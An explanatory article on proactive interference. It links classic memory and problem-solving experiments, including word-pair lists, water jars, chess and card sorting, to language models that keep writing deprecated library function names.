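# Proactive interference and why language models revert to old rules

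## What proactive interference is, and where it could arise in a language model

Proactive interference occurs when old learning blocks new learning. For example, a person who has learned one answer to a question may keep recalling it after the answer changes. Psychologists have studied the effect in people since the 1890s. More recently, researchers have looked for it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. These models sometimes keep following a rule after a user says it has changed.

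One example is a renamed function in pandas, a Python library for working with tables of data. For years, programmers used a function named `applymap` to apply an operation to every cell of a table. Version 2.1.0 renamed it `map`, according to the pandas documentation. The old name still worked in version 2.1.2 but produced a warning, according to note.nkmk.me's *pandas*, a tutorial on these functions. Version 3.0.0 removed the old name, according to pandas' *What's new in 3.0.0* (2026), so code that calls `applymap` on a table now fails.

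A programmer who has typed `applymap` thousands of times could read about the new name, understand the change, and still type `applymap` the next morning. A model trained on years of public code may do the same, even with a note about the new name in its context.

Programmers make mistakes of this kind. In *Here We Go Again*, Shrestha, Botta and colleagues (2020) interviewed 16 professionals who had recently switched programming languages. One had moved from R, which numbers the items of a list from 1, to Python, which numbers them from 0, and described losing five minutes after typing `a[1]` for the first item. The researchers also read 450 Stack Overflow questions, 30 for each of 15 pairs of languages, and found that 276 (61 per cent) contained a wrong assumption that came from the other language. This percentage doesn't measure how often programmers make such mistakes, because people post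 questions when they are stuck. Switching to a new language is also a much bigger change than learning one new name.

*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from PyTorch, a machine learning library. A language model completed the same piece of code three times and each time wrote the outdated `torch.svd` instead of the current `torch.linalg.svd`. The example illustrates a selection method that keeps only code for which all three completions contain the old name, so it shows that models write old names but not how often they do.

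### The two directions, and what counts as an intrusion

In proactive interference, earlier learning makes later learning harder to acquire or recall. Retroactive interference is the reverse, where later learning makes earlier learning harder to recall. The programmer who types `applymap` after the function was renamed `map` shows proactive interference. If she has used `map` for two years and can't remember the old name when she has to repair a script for an old version of pandas, the interference is retroactive. The terms are easy to confuse, and a review by two specialists swaps them in one sentence. "Proactive" means that the effect runs forward in time, from the old material to the new.

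The old rule is the answer, method or instruction that a learner acquires first, and the new rule is the one meant to replace it. Reversion means following the old rule after the new one has been taught or stated. An intrusion is a single wrong answer that would have been right under the old rule. For example, a programmer who types `applymap` after learning that pandas renamed it `map` has made an intrusion. Typing `mapcells`, a name pandas has never used, is a different kind of mistake, and the old rule may have played no part in it.

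Old learning can also help, which psychologists call facilitation. One of the questions that Shrestha and colleagues read came from a Java programmer who correctly guessed that a feature familiar from Java would shorten a line of Kotlin. Old learning also helps a lot with the renamed function, because someone who knows `applymap` already knows what `map` does and what to pass to it, and only has to relearn the name.

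"Interference" can mean either an observed loss of performance or a mechanism that produces the loss. *Interference theory*, MacLeod's history of the field, traces the first, narrower sense to the psychologist Charles Osgood, who proposed in 1946 to use "interference" only for the measured loss and "inhibition" for a mental process that might or might not cause it. (Older papers call proactive interference "proactive inhibition".) Osgood's usage suits a comparison between people and models because a researcher can measure the same kind of loss in both without assuming that a brain and a neural network produce it in the same way.

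### The A-B, A-D design

People who learn two things in a row may do worse on the second for reasons other than interference, such as tiredness. To isolate the effect of the old answer, experimenters use the A-B, A-D design, which pairs the same cue (A) first with one response (B) and then with another (D). *The Mechanisms Underlying Interference and Inhibition* (Kliegl and Bäuml, 2021) gives the example of a participant who learns the pair house–rent in a first list and house–lease in a second, then sees "house" at the test and has to produce "lease".

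The control condition is A-B, C-D. Here too the participant learns a pair from each list, say earth–round and then table–cook, but the second pair has a cue of its own. The amount of learning and the time between the lists stay the same. All that differs is whether the cue in the second list already has an answer attached to it. The size of the effect is a subtraction:

proactive interference = share of D responses recalled in the control − share of D responses recalled when the cue is reused

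Suppose that people recall 70 per cent of the control responses and 50 per cent of the responses to reused cues. Proactive interference is then 20 percentage points. Answering "rent" is an intrusion and giving no answer is not, but both errors add to the 20 points. An intrusion is direct evidence of the old rule, while a blank is evidence of it only through comparison with the control.

To measure retroactive interference, the experimenter uses the same two lists and changes only the final question, asking for "rent" instead of "lease". Many psychologists, including MacLeod, write this design as A-B, A-C.

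In the renamed-function case, the cue is the code leading up to the point where a programmer wants to apply a function to every cell of a table. The old response, B, is `applymap`, and the new response, D, is `map`. A control would be a function that is new to the library and replaces nothing. In real code, unlike in a word list, one cue may allow many responses. Liu and colleagues give a second example, in which a model completed the same code five times to check whether an object was close enough to its goal. One completion used the outdated `torch.norm`, one used its replacement, `torch.linalg.norm`, and three used other functions. So a model that avoids the old name has not necessarily adopted the new one.

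MacLeod credits the first experiments on interference to John Bergström. In Bergström's studies, published in 1893 and 1894, people sorted a deck of 80 cards into piles, then sorted it again with the piles in new places. He wanted to know how "the old habit resists displacement" when a person changes to a new way of doing something. In 1900 Georg Müller and Alfons Pilzecker described and named the retroactive kind of interference, which held most researchers' attention for the next half century. Benton Underwood's 1957 paper traced much ordinary forgetting to earlier learning and turned researchers' attention to the proactive kind.

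### How a language model learns and how it reads

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Apart from randomness in this choice, the output depends on the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and on the prompt, which is all the text the model has at the time of use, including what it has written so far.

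Most of what a language model's weights encode comes from pretraining. The model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable after similar text. Qwen2.5-Coder, one of the models in the study by Liu and colleagues, trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens. Each old script that calls `applymap` makes the model slightly more likely to produce `applymap` in similar code. After pandas renamed `applymap` to `map`, the old scripts stayed on the web, so later models train on them along with newer scripts that call `map`.

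Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a few thousand examples that use `map`. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so raising the probability of `map` at some point in the code lowers the combined probability of the alternatives there. This doesn't necessarily undo the tendency to produce `applymap` that the model learned in pretraining. The old name may still be more probable in code that looks unlike the fine-tuning examples.

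Reading a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. A note about the new name can guide the model while the note is in the prompt, but a new conversation without it starts from the same weights as before.

The model draws on its prompt through a mechanism called attention. As it works out the next token, it gives each position j in the text so far a score sⱼ for how relevant that position appears, and turns the scores into attention weights:

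aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

Attention weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The model uses them to take a weighted average of the information from all the positions. It computes attention weights anew for every prompt, unlike the weights learned in training, which stay fixed during use.

Since the total is fixed, a line of the prompt can gain attention only if others lose it. Suppose one line gives the new name and n lines use the old one, and the new line scores higher than each old line by a margin d. If each line is treated as a single position and the rest of the text is ignored, the new line's share of the attention is exp(d) / (exp(d) + n). With a margin of 1, the new line gets 73 per cent against a single old line and 23 per cent against nine. Old material could crowd out new material in this way. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens in a real model, because a real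 model runs many attention operations in parallel and in successive layers, and training may well have taught it to give the latest statement a margin large enough to outweigh the old lines.

### Where an old rule can meet a new one

Proactive interference can occur only after a model has been exposed to both the old rule and the new one. If its training text ends before `applymap` was renamed and its prompt doesn't mention the change, the model writes `applymap` because it lacks the new name, and the remedy is to provide it. The three models that Liu and colleagues studied have training data that ends between February 2023 and February 2024, so the same library change may appear in one model's training text and come too late for another's.

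Once the model has met both, the two rules can be in any of three arrangements.

The old rule and the new one may both be in the prompt. In a long working session, the prompt might contain several scripts that call `applymap`, then a message saying the function has been renamed, then a request for more code. Wang and Sun (2025) tested a simple version of this in *Unable to Forget*. According to *Learning to Forget* (2026), the model in that test reads a stream of keys and values in which later values overwrite earlier ones, and must then give the latest value. This comes close to the A-B, A-D design, with the key as the cue. If the model answers with an earlier value from the prompt, the intrusion is called an old-value error. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), which compares proactive and retroactive interference in 39 models, just uses "intrusion".

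The old rule may be in a model's weights and the new one in the prompt, as when a model trained on old scripts is given the current documentation. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, gave 11 models notes on changes to Python libraries and asked for code that followed them. One note covered SciPy's removal of `scipy.histogram`, which programmers should replace by using `numpy.histogram` directly. To keep the new rules out of the weights, the researchers took changes only from library versions released after December 2023, later than the training data of most widely used models at the time. Of the 270 changes, 45 retire a function, 128 alter one and 97 add one. The additions displace no old function, so they could serve as a C-D control, though only a rough one because a new function may be harder or easier to use than a changed one.

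Both rules may also be stored in the weights, either because the pretraining text mixed old scripts with new ones or because someone later fine-tuned the model on the new rule. Liu and colleagues studied this case by comparing eight methods of further training meant to stop three small coding models from producing outdated names.

Results from one arrangement are weak evidence about the others, and an average over all three would have no clear meaning. When both rules are in the prompt, the experimenter decides how often the old one appears and can pick arbitrary pairs that pretraining does not favour. When the old rule comes from pretraining, its strength depends on how often it occurred in trillions of tokens, which outsiders can rarely check. The studies also used different models. Liu and colleagues tested models with between 1.3 and 3 billion weights, Ashik and colleagues included older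 systems such as CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, and neither group tested a leading model of late 2026.

The remedies also differ. A user who finds old scripts in the prompt can delete them before asking for new code, but editing the prompt doesn't remove what the model learned in pretraining, which is stored in its weights.

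## How earlier lists and word pairs block later ones

Underwood's 1957 paper challenged the usual explanation of forgetting. If someone learned a list of words in the laboratory and had forgotten much of it a week later, psychologists blamed whatever the person had learned during the week.

Underwood collected every study he could find that tested people's recall of a final list after 24 hours and reported how many lists they had learned before it. People who had learned many earlier lists forgot about 75 per cent of the final one, compared with about 25 per cent for people who had learned none. Everyone waited 24 hours, so a longer wait can't explain the difference. Earlier lists therefore accounted for roughly 50 of the 75 points, or two-thirds of the loss.

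According to MacLeod, Underwood concluded that published rates of forgetting were perhaps three times too high, because experimenters had nearly always tested people who had already learned several lists. The extreme case was Hermann Ebbinghaus, who had memorised a vast number of lists and whose experiments on himself, published in 1885, gave psychologists their picture of rapid forgetting. Underwood suspected that even the remaining 25 per cent came mainly from things people had learned before they entered the laboratory. This is hard to test, because every participant has such earlier learning.

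Comparing results across studies is risky because the studies with many earlier lists may have differed from the others in other ways, such as the difficulty of the words. But Underwood and a colleague had already found the same pattern within one study in 1950. The more lists people had learned before the final one, the worse they recalled it, and the decline was steep. Early lists can also interfere with much later ones. In a 1948 experiment by Richard Bugelski, people learning their tenth list still produced intrusions from their first.

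### Interference within seconds

Underwood's evidence came from lists that people recalled a day later. In the Brown-Peterson task, from the late 1950s, people learn and forget in less than half a minute. A person hears three consonants, counts backwards to prevent rehearsal, and then tries to recall the consonants. When Lloyd and Margaret Peterson ran the task in 1959, recall fell from almost perfect after 3 seconds to below 10 per cent after 18. The memory seemed to fade with time, and the Petersons saw no role for proactive interference.

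However, they had averaged their results over many trials. In 1962, Geoffrey Keppel and Underwood looked at the first few trials separately and found that people forgot almost nothing on the first one. In this task, recall drops as the delay grows and then settles at a steady level. Loftus and Patterson (1975), in *Components of Short-Term Proactive Interference*, report that in one of the 1962 experiments this level was .99 on the first trial and .58 by the third. Bennett (1971), in *Theoretical Implications of Proactive Interference in Short-Term Memory*, plots the results of another experiment in the series, which compared delays of 3 and 18 seconds after up to five earlier trials. The longer delay made no noticeable difference on the first trial, but recall fell more steeply with delay on each later trial.

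Fading can't explain why recall after 18 seconds was so much worse on the third trial than on the first, because the consonants should have faded on the first trial too. They may have faded a little on that trial despite the score of .99, since people can lose some of a memory and still have enough left to answer correctly.

The trials in this task share no cue like "house", only a question that always asks for the items just presented, and the answers to earlier trials are nearly right. The errors fit this description. In a 1965 study that Bennett reports, most intrusions came from the trial just before and almost none from nine trials back. Words that intruded from the previous trial kept their old place in the sequence in up to 80 per cent of cases. Recall fell over the first few trials, then improved slowly over several tens of trials. Bennett puts the improvement down to practice.

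### Stronger old learning and longer delays

According to a review by Kliegl and Bäuml (2021), *Buildup and release from proactive interference*, more practice on the old pairs in word-pair experiments generally increases proactive interference, as we would expect if the old answers cause it, though a 1966 study is an exception. More practice on the new pairs reduces it.

A second exception comes from an experiment in *Retrieval Competition in Proactive Interference* (Zhang, Tang and Liu, 2025), in which 62 students learned words paired with pictures. One group studied the old list once and the other three times, and then everyone studied the new list once. Half of the new list's pictures came from the old list but were paired with different words, and the other half were new and served as the control. At the test, the students saw each picture and could type both words if it had been paired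 with two.

Studying the old list three times instead of once roughly doubled immediate recall of the old words, from 37 to 73 per cent, but interference hardly changed. It was 11 percentage points after one round and 9 after three, or about two pairs out of 18 in each group. The comparison between the groups is less secure because the group that studied the old list three times also recalled more of the new list overall, though both groups had studied the new list once. The groups may therefore have differed in more than how well they had learned the old list.

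A gap between the old list and the new one generally reduces interference, as John Bergström noticed in his card-sorting experiments in the 1890s, while a delay between the new list and the test generally increases it. Kliegl and Bäuml note that experimenters often find no proactive interference when they test people immediately, but find it when they test them later.

People forget old answers more slowly than new ones over this second kind of delay. In 1948 Underwood taught people two lists in quick succession, with the same cues but different responses. Five hours later they recalled more of the new list than of the old. After two days they recalled the two equally well, because they had forgotten some of the new list and none of the old one. In 1954 George Briggs showed people a cue and asked for the first response that came to mind. They gave fewer old responses as they learned the new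 list, then more again some time after they had stopped learning it. Psychologists call this return of an old response spontaneous recovery, a term from research on animals, where a response that has stopped for lack of reward comes back after a rest.

In Underwood's experiment, recall of the old response held steady while recall of the new one declined, so the old response need not become easier to recall. *Interference and Forgetting*, an encyclopedia entry on this research, adds that the old response may also decline if the person had learned even earlier responses to the same cue.

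Zhang and colleagues found that interference shrank with delay, the reverse of the usual effect. When they retested their students after 24 hours, it had fallen to 2 points in the group that had studied the old list once and to 6 points in the group that had studied it three times. They interpret this as a sign that interference from well-learned material lasts longer, but the numbers are too close to show that. Only the 6-point figure differs reliably from zero, but each figure has a standard error of almost 3 points, and they found no reliable difference between the groups in how interference changed. The evidence for an overall decline from the first test to the second is stronger, though the decline may partly be due to the students having practised recalling the same pairs the day before.

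### In memory but out of reach

Someone who sees "house" and can't produce "lease" may have lost the pair from memory, or may still have it but be unable to retrieve it. Accounts of interference differ on which of these happens. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) named the distinction and showed how to test for it in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*. Information is available if it is still in memory, and accessible if the person can retrieve it with the cues at hand.

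In one experiment, 929 high-school students heard lists of words in which each word or group of words followed its category name, such as "weapons" before "bomb, cannon". Half the students then got a blank answer sheet, and half got a sheet that listed the categories. Both groups had the same experience until then, so any difference in recall had to come from retrieval. On the longest list with one word per category, the category names raised recall by 19.8 words, from about 16 of the 48 to about 36. Guessing explains little of this, because people asked to name members of a category seldom produce the particular words on the list. When the students with blank sheets later got the category names, they recalled additional words on all but one of the nine lists.

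Failing to recall something is therefore poor evidence that the memory is gone. The experiment didn't test interference between an old list and a new one, so it doesn't show whether interference erases memories or makes them harder to retrieve. Interference experiments need their own way to tell these apart.

### Competition between answers

In the oldest account, proposed by John McGeoch in the 1930s, learning a new response leaves the old one at full strength, and the two compete at the test. *Short-Term Reductions in Retroactive Inhibition as a Function of Unreinforced Recall* (Delprato, 1968) explains that, on this account, the cue brings both responses to mind and the person gives the stronger one. Competition can produce blanks as well as intrusions. If the two responses are about equally strong, each may block the other, so the person says nothing. The person may also think of the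 wrong response, recognise that it is wrong and keep quiet.

A later model of memory, Search of Associative Memory, turns this into arithmetic. The probability that a cue brings up one response on a given attempt is that response's share of the total strength attached to the cue:

P(D) = strength of D / (strength of B + strength of D)

If "rent" and "lease" have equal strength, "lease" comes up half the time. If further study makes "rent" three times as strong, "lease" comes up only a quarter of the time. This matches the usual finding that interference grows with practice on the old pairs. It fits less well with the result from Zhang and colleagues, who suggest that a competing answer may cause interference simply by being present, however strong it is. But their students could make several attempts and give both answers, so a strong old answer blocked the new one less than it would in a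 test that allows one response.

In 1940, Arthur Melton and Jean Irwin found a more serious problem for McGeoch's theory. They studied retroactive interference and varied how many times people practised the new list. If competition caused all the forgetting, intrusions from the new list should have risen and fallen with the amount forgotten. Both rose at first, but with much more practice, intrusions dropped sharply while people still had about as much trouble recalling the old list. Melton and Irwin called whatever caused the rest of the forgetting "Factor X".

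In 1950, Underwood tested whether people had thought of the wrong responses without saying them, which could have reconciled the results with McGeoch's account. The standard procedure gave people two seconds to answer. If they spent that time rejecting wrong responses, a longer limit should have let them find the right one. Underwood extended the limit to eight seconds, but the extra time did not bring the expected improvement.

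### Unlearning and recovery

Melton and Irwin guessed that Factor X was unlearning. In their account, the old responses keep coming to mind while people study the new list. Because those responses are now wrong and go unrewarded, the tendency to give them weakens, much as an animal stops pressing a lever that no longer delivers food.

To test this idea, Jean Barnes and Underwood devised a measure of the old responses in 1959 that competition could not distort. People learned eight pairs, each a nonsense syllable with an adjective, until they got through the list once without a mistake. They then practised new adjectives for the same syllables, with separate groups doing one, five, ten or twenty trials. Finally, they saw the eight syllables and had four minutes to write down both adjectives for each. They did not have to choose between the responses, remember which list each came from or hurry.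 Even so, the more people had practised the new list, the fewer old adjectives they could write. The time spent on the new list could not by itself explain the drop.

Delprato describes this as the first conclusive evidence for unlearning. Barnes and Underwood used the word more cautiously, because they thought the tendency to give the old response had weakened but the response itself was still in memory. Delprato's own experiment supports their view. After people had learned two lists, he asked some of them to recall the old one twelve more times without telling them whether they were right. They then recalled more of the old list on the final test, whereas they should have recalled less if unrewarded recall weakens a response. Spending the same seven minutes on an unrelated task made no difference. People can't retrieve a response that has left their memory, so at least some of the "unlearned"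 responses must have still been there.

Unlearning by itself should reduce proactive interference, because a weakened old answer interferes less with the new one. The interference returns when the old answer later recovers. This would explain why people often do well on a new list right after learning it but worse a day or two later, even though they have learned nothing else with the same cues in between.

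The same pattern can arise without any unlearning. Ger-Jan Mensink and Jeroen Raaijmakers showed this in 1988 with a version of Search of Associative Memory in which the learner's setting, including the room, mood and passing thoughts, drifts over time. Just after the person learns the new list, the setting has changed little, which favours the new answers. That advantage fades as the setting drifts. Suppose the new answer starts with a strength of 3 and the old one with a strength of 1, so the old answer's share is 25 per cent. If the new answer drops to 1.5 and the old one stays at 1, the old answer's share rises to 40 per cent, so it appears to recover without having gained any strength. In simulations, the model reproduced both spontaneous recovery and the results of Barnes and Underwood.

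### Too many items on one cue

The more items a cue is linked to, the less likely it is to bring up any one of them. Olga and Michael Watkins named this cue overload in 1975, and competition between two responses is a small case of it. The idea also applies to tasks without word pairs, such as the Brown-Peterson task and the studies Underwood pooled. There the items share a general cue, such as the kind of material or the laboratory where they were learned, and each new list links more items to that cue.

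Interference affects speed as well as accuracy. In 1974 John Anderson taught participants sentences that placed people in locations. The more sentences a person or location appeared in, the longer participants took to confirm that they had learned any one of those sentences. In a later experiment he gave participants extra practice on the overlapping material until they could recall it as often as the control material, but they were still slower. A test that measures only accuracy can therefore miss interference.

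John Wixted and Doug Rohrer used response times to study how people recall words from an overloaded cue. In the Brown-Peterson task, people took longer on average to recall each word when they had studied more lists before. Longer times suggest a search through a larger set of candidates, so people seemed to be searching old lists along with the latest one. This would also explain why switching to a new kind of material, say from fruits to professions, restores recall.

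Cue overload describes when interference occurs better than it explains why. A cue linked to many items could fail because the items compete, because the search takes too long, or because the person finds several items and can't tell which one is wanted.

### Confusion about which list an item came from

Underwood had proposed the last of these in 1945. Right after learning, people can easily tell the new list from the old one because one is clearly more recent. A day later, both lists are about a day old, so they are harder to tell apart. On this account, the person may remember both "rent" and "lease" perfectly well and have forgotten only which came second.

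Bennett tested for such confusion with a version of the Brown-Peterson task that required no recall. At the end of each trial, people saw two words and chose the one that had just been presented. The wrong word was either new to the experiment or came from an earlier trial. People made more mistakes when the wrong word came from a more recent trial, and more after a longer delay. Since the right word was in front of them, a blocked search can't account for these errors. Bennett concluded that any plausible model of forgetting must allow for confusion between memories. His own simple model, in which every memory seems either "recent" or "old", predicted choices well when both words had appeared in the experiment but failed when the wrong word was new. Mercer (2025) also discusses this kind of interference, which arises when a particular earlier item reappears in a later recognition test.

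Confusion can't be the whole cause, though, because interference persists when people don't need to know which list a word came from. Zhang and colleagues found it in an immediate test that accepted both answers. *Conditions of proactive inhibition in free recall* (1972) describes a more direct comparison, in which some people learned one list of 20 items and others learned two. Of those who learned two, some had to recall only the newer list and others could recall both. Those who recalled only the newer list remembered more of it than those who could recall both. If people were mainly confused about which list was which, permission to recall both should have helped. It probably didn't because of output interference, in which recalling some items makes it harder to recall the rest.

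### Weaker learning of later material

All these explanations assume that people learn the new material properly but have trouble remembering it later. Perhaps they learn it less well to begin with, because their attention flags or their memory is already busy. Some evidence for this comes from a 1975 study by Randall Engle, in which people's pupils, which widen with attention, grew smaller from one list to the next. Michael Kane and Engle reported in 2000 that people who are good at holding information in mind while working on something else normally suffer less from proactive interference, but that doing a second task while studying increased their interference. People who scored low on this ability suffered strong interference with or without the second task.

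Loftus and Patterson tested the idea by returning to the same words later. They gave 256 students a series of Brown-Peterson trials with three words each, in blocks of three trials drawn from one category. On a random half of the trials, the students kept reading digits aloud instead of recalling the words. The trials without recall mattered because recalling a word strengthens it, and students recall more words on early trials. At the end, Loftus and Patterson unexpectedly asked the students to write down every word from the experiment.

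On trials with a recall test, students recalled .88 of the words on the first trial of a block, .70 on the second and .61 on the third. If they had learned the later words less well, the surprise test should have shown a similar drop. But on that test they recalled .30, .30 and .28 of the words they had not been asked to recall before. A final test with category names as cues did show a small decline, from .43 to .39, but it disappeared when the researchers excluded words that students had already produced as intrusions on other trials. So the students had learned the later words about as well as the earlier ones, and mostly had trouble retrieving them 15 seconds after seeing them. The result covers only three trials at a time, and attention might well flag over a longer session.

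### What psychologists agree on and what they dispute

Most psychologists now accept that interference, not the passage of time, is the main cause of forgetting, and that much of it happens at retrieval. Most of the mathematical models that MacLeod reviews include both competition between memories and changes in the learner's setting. Researchers who once treated these as rival explanations now mostly ask how much each contributes. The answer may depend on the test. Simon Dennis and Michael Humphreys argued in 2001 that interference in recall comes from other items on the list, while interference in recognition comes from the other settings in which a person has encountered the same word. Amy Criss and Richard Shiffrin replied in 2004 that both sources affect recognition. Malmberg, Criss and colleagues (2012) later reported a result that is hard to explain by changes in setting alone and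 points to other stored information about the material.

Unlearning is more controversial. Few current models include it, and gradual changes in the learner's setting can explain much of the evidence for it. Some researchers think people actively suppress competing memories, while others find the evidence for suppression inconclusive. Psychologists also disagree about how much of the interference is due to weaker learning. Loftus and Patterson's surprise test is evidence against this explanation, but Kliegl and Bäuml conclude from the wider literature that both learning and retrieval generally contribute.

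Old and new answers may not always get in each other's way. Zhang and colleagues found that students who recalled one of a picture's two words were slightly more likely than chance to recall the other. They suggest that people had linked the two words in memory, but some pictures may also have been more memorable and helped with both words. In 1971, Edwin Martin had found no connection between recall of the old response and recall of the new one. If competition were the only process at work, recalling one should have made recalling the other less likely, and neither study found that.

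## How a practised method blocks a better one

In the memory experiments, people first learned particular answers, such as "rent" for "house". People also learn methods, and a practised method can keep them from seeing a better one. Psychologists call this a mental set, or Einstellung, from the German for "attitude". For example, a programmer who has always gone through tables with a loop may keep writing loops where one call to `map` would do.

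### Luchins's water jars

Abraham Luchins published the best-known demonstration in 1942. Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, traces the idea to unpublished experiments in Berlin in the late 1920s. Luchins asked people to imagine three jars of known size and an unlimited supply of water, and to measure out a target amount. The jars had no markings, so people could measure only by filling them and pouring from one to another.

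Suppose jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. One solution is to fill B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice, which leaves B − A − 2C. This method solves all the practice problems and the "critical" problems that follow, but the critical problems also have a much shorter solution, A − C or A + C. The next problem, called the "extinction" problem, can be solved by the short method but not the long one. The table gives examples from the series, which DePaul University's *The water jar problem* reproduces.

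| Type of problem | A | B | C | Target | Result of B − A − 2C | Short method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | neither works |
| Practice | 14 | 163 | 25 | 99 | 99 | neither works |
| Critical | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | A − C |
| Critical | 15 | 39 | 3 | 18 | 18 | A + C |
| Extinction | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | A − C |

In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) report that over 80 per cent of people who had practised the long method kept using it on the critical problems. On the extinction problem, 64 per cent failed, compared with 5 per cent of a control group without the practice. In *Increasing Resistance to the Negative Effects of Set*, Chance (1973) reports that people without the practice nearly always use the short method on the critical problems, so it is not hard to find.

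Luchins believed that one practice problem had as much effect as many. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, tested this with 81 students, who solved between 0 and 40 practice problems. Without practice, 76 per cent used the short method on both of the first two critical problems. After a single practice problem only 22 per cent did, and after 40 only 7 per cent. Many students failed the extinction problem only after much more practice. At least 89 per cent solved it after ten practice problems or fewer, but only 75 per cent did after 20 and 43 per cent after 40.

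A little practice therefore made most students overlook the short method, but they could still find it when they needed it. The groups were small, so the percentages are uncertain. The results also differ from Luchins's, in which most people failed the extinction problem after only a few practice problems. His participants included many schoolchildren, which may explain part of the difference.

Some students went back to the long method even after it had failed. Everyone who had solved ten practice problems also solved the extinction problem, which only the short method solves. But only 60 per cent of them used the short method on both of the next two problems, where either method worked.

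### Warnings and time pressure

Luchins had some participants write "Don't be blind" on their papers just before the critical problems. More than half of them then used the short method on the remaining problems. The warning did not specify what to look for, and some children took it as just a few more words to remember.

Luchins and Edith Luchins wrote in a 1950 paper, whose opening Psychology Software Tools reprints, that most other attempts to prevent the set did little. Their attempts included using real jars and liquid, according to Shulman. Chance tried to train people to drop a set without any warning. In one exercise, people unscrambled the names of five animals and then a sixth word, "birch", which broke the pattern. He found only modest evidence that such training helps with later problems.

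Time pressure made people more likely to stick with the practised method. Luchins told 98 schoolchildren that they were taking a speed test that would count towards their grades, and all but three failed the extinction problem. Without the pressure, 58 per cent of children failed it. In a 1950 experiment that Shulman describes, Milton Rokeach varied how long people had to wait between seeing a problem and writing down a solution. People with less time to think used the long method more often.

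### Familiar moves in chess

The jar experiments involved only a few practice problems, so they can't show what years of experience do. Bilalić and colleagues gave strong chess players a position in which White could force checkmate in two ways. One was the "smothered mate", a five-move sequence that young players commonly learn. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win and thought aloud as they searched.

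All the players noticed the smothered mate first. All six grandmasters then found the shorter win, but only half of the international masters and 18 per cent of the masters did. None of the candidate masters, who rank just below masters, found it. When the researchers moved one black bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked, all the players who had missed the shorter win found it.

With the smothered mate on the board, the experts did about as well as players three standard deviations weaker who saw only the second position, which had no smothered mate. A player that much weaker almost never beats the stronger one. Other experts expected a smaller effect, predicting that 74 per cent of masters and 59 per cent of candidate masters would find the shorter win.

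The effect was smaller in stronger players, whereas in the jar experiments more practice made it larger. This may be because the jar participants practised only one method, while chess players also meet the less familiar method as they improve. In the Search of Associative Memory model of recall, practising one response lowers the other's share of the total strength, but practising both need not. Bilalić and colleagues similarly suggest that the strongest players had a stronger memory of the three-move win.

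An exception to a rule can also block a better move. In a third experiment, 12 chess players who specialised in one opening saw a position where a standard plan worked, then one where the placement of a bishop ruled it out. All of them handled both correctly. In a third position, the bishop was still in the awkward place, but other changes made the plan work again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, but the fifth and the seven other players did not. Most players considered the plan and rejected it.

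### Where the players looked

Players who missed the three-move win searched for about as long as those who found it, typically eight or nine seconds. To see what players did in that time, the researchers tracked the eyes of another group of candidate masters. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) report that these players said they were looking for a shorter solution, but their eyes stayed mostly on the squares involved in the smothered mate. The researchers conclude that a first idea directs attention towards whatever fits it, without the person noticing.

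The familiar solution also slowed players down after it stopped working. Players who had first seen the position with both solutions took 78 seconds to solve the version with only the shorter one. Players of similar strength who started with that version took 37 seconds.

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested whether players still choose a familiar move when it is bad. They gave 17 experts and 17 novices four positions, each with a tempting move that resembled a well-known checkmate. In one position the tempting move was good but not the best, and eight players in each group chose it. In the other three it was a blunder, and all the experts and most of the novices avoided it.

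Most players later said that they had still thought of the familiar move before any other, and the experts looked at that part of the board within about 0.4 seconds on average. When the move was a blunder, the players gradually turned their attention elsewhere. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that seeing a move fail motivates people to look for another, and that they lack this motivation when the move is good. The evidence is limited because only one position had a good familiar move, and it always came before the three with blunders. By the time they reached those three, some players may have learned to distrust tempting checkmates.

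Eye movements are also an imperfect guide to what a player is thinking. The experts who found the best move sometimes looked back at the familiar area because they were planning how to bring another piece there. They looked at it many times but briefly, while the players who chose the familiar move looked for longer each time.

### Familiar words in anagrams

Most adults are experts at recognising words, which can make anagrams harder to solve. Ellis and Reingold (2014), in *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving*, showed 60 students three letters in the middle of a screen and three more around them. The students had to make a five-letter word from the three middle letters and two of the others. For example, C, U and T make "touch" when combined with O and H, and the three middle letters could appear either as "cut" or in a scrambled order.

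Students took an average of 15.3 seconds when the middle letters formed a word and 13.4 seconds when they didn't. They solved about half the anagrams either way. When the middle letters formed a word, students took those letters in faster but spent longer looking at each of the other letters, perhaps because a complete word is harder to break up.

### Hidden changes of rule

In the jar and chess problems, people can keep an old method without making an error. Card-sorting tests change the rule so that the old one gives wrong answers. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which dates from 1948, uses four reference cards showing one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. The person places each new card under one of these, and the tester says only whether the choice was right. At first the rule may be to match by colour. After ten correct choices in a row, the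 tester switches to another rule, such as shape, without saying so.

Suppose the next card shows three red stars. It matches the red triangle by colour, the green stars by shape and the yellow crosses by number. A person who keeps choosing the red triangle after the rule switches from colour to shape is making perseverative errors, a kind of intrusion. The first such error is unavoidable, since the person can't know the rule has changed until the tester says "wrong". Healthy adults usually adjust after a few errors. In 1963 Brenda Milner found that patients with surgical damage to part of the frontal lobes made many more.

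A high score doesn't show why someone perseverates. The person may not have realised that the rule changed, or may know that colour is no longer the rule but be unable to work out the new one. Some cards match a single reference card in two ways. A card with one red star matches the card with one red triangle in both colour and number, so putting it there doesn't reveal which rule the person was following. In 1976 Hazel Nelson introduced a version that leaves out these cards and tells people when the rule changes.

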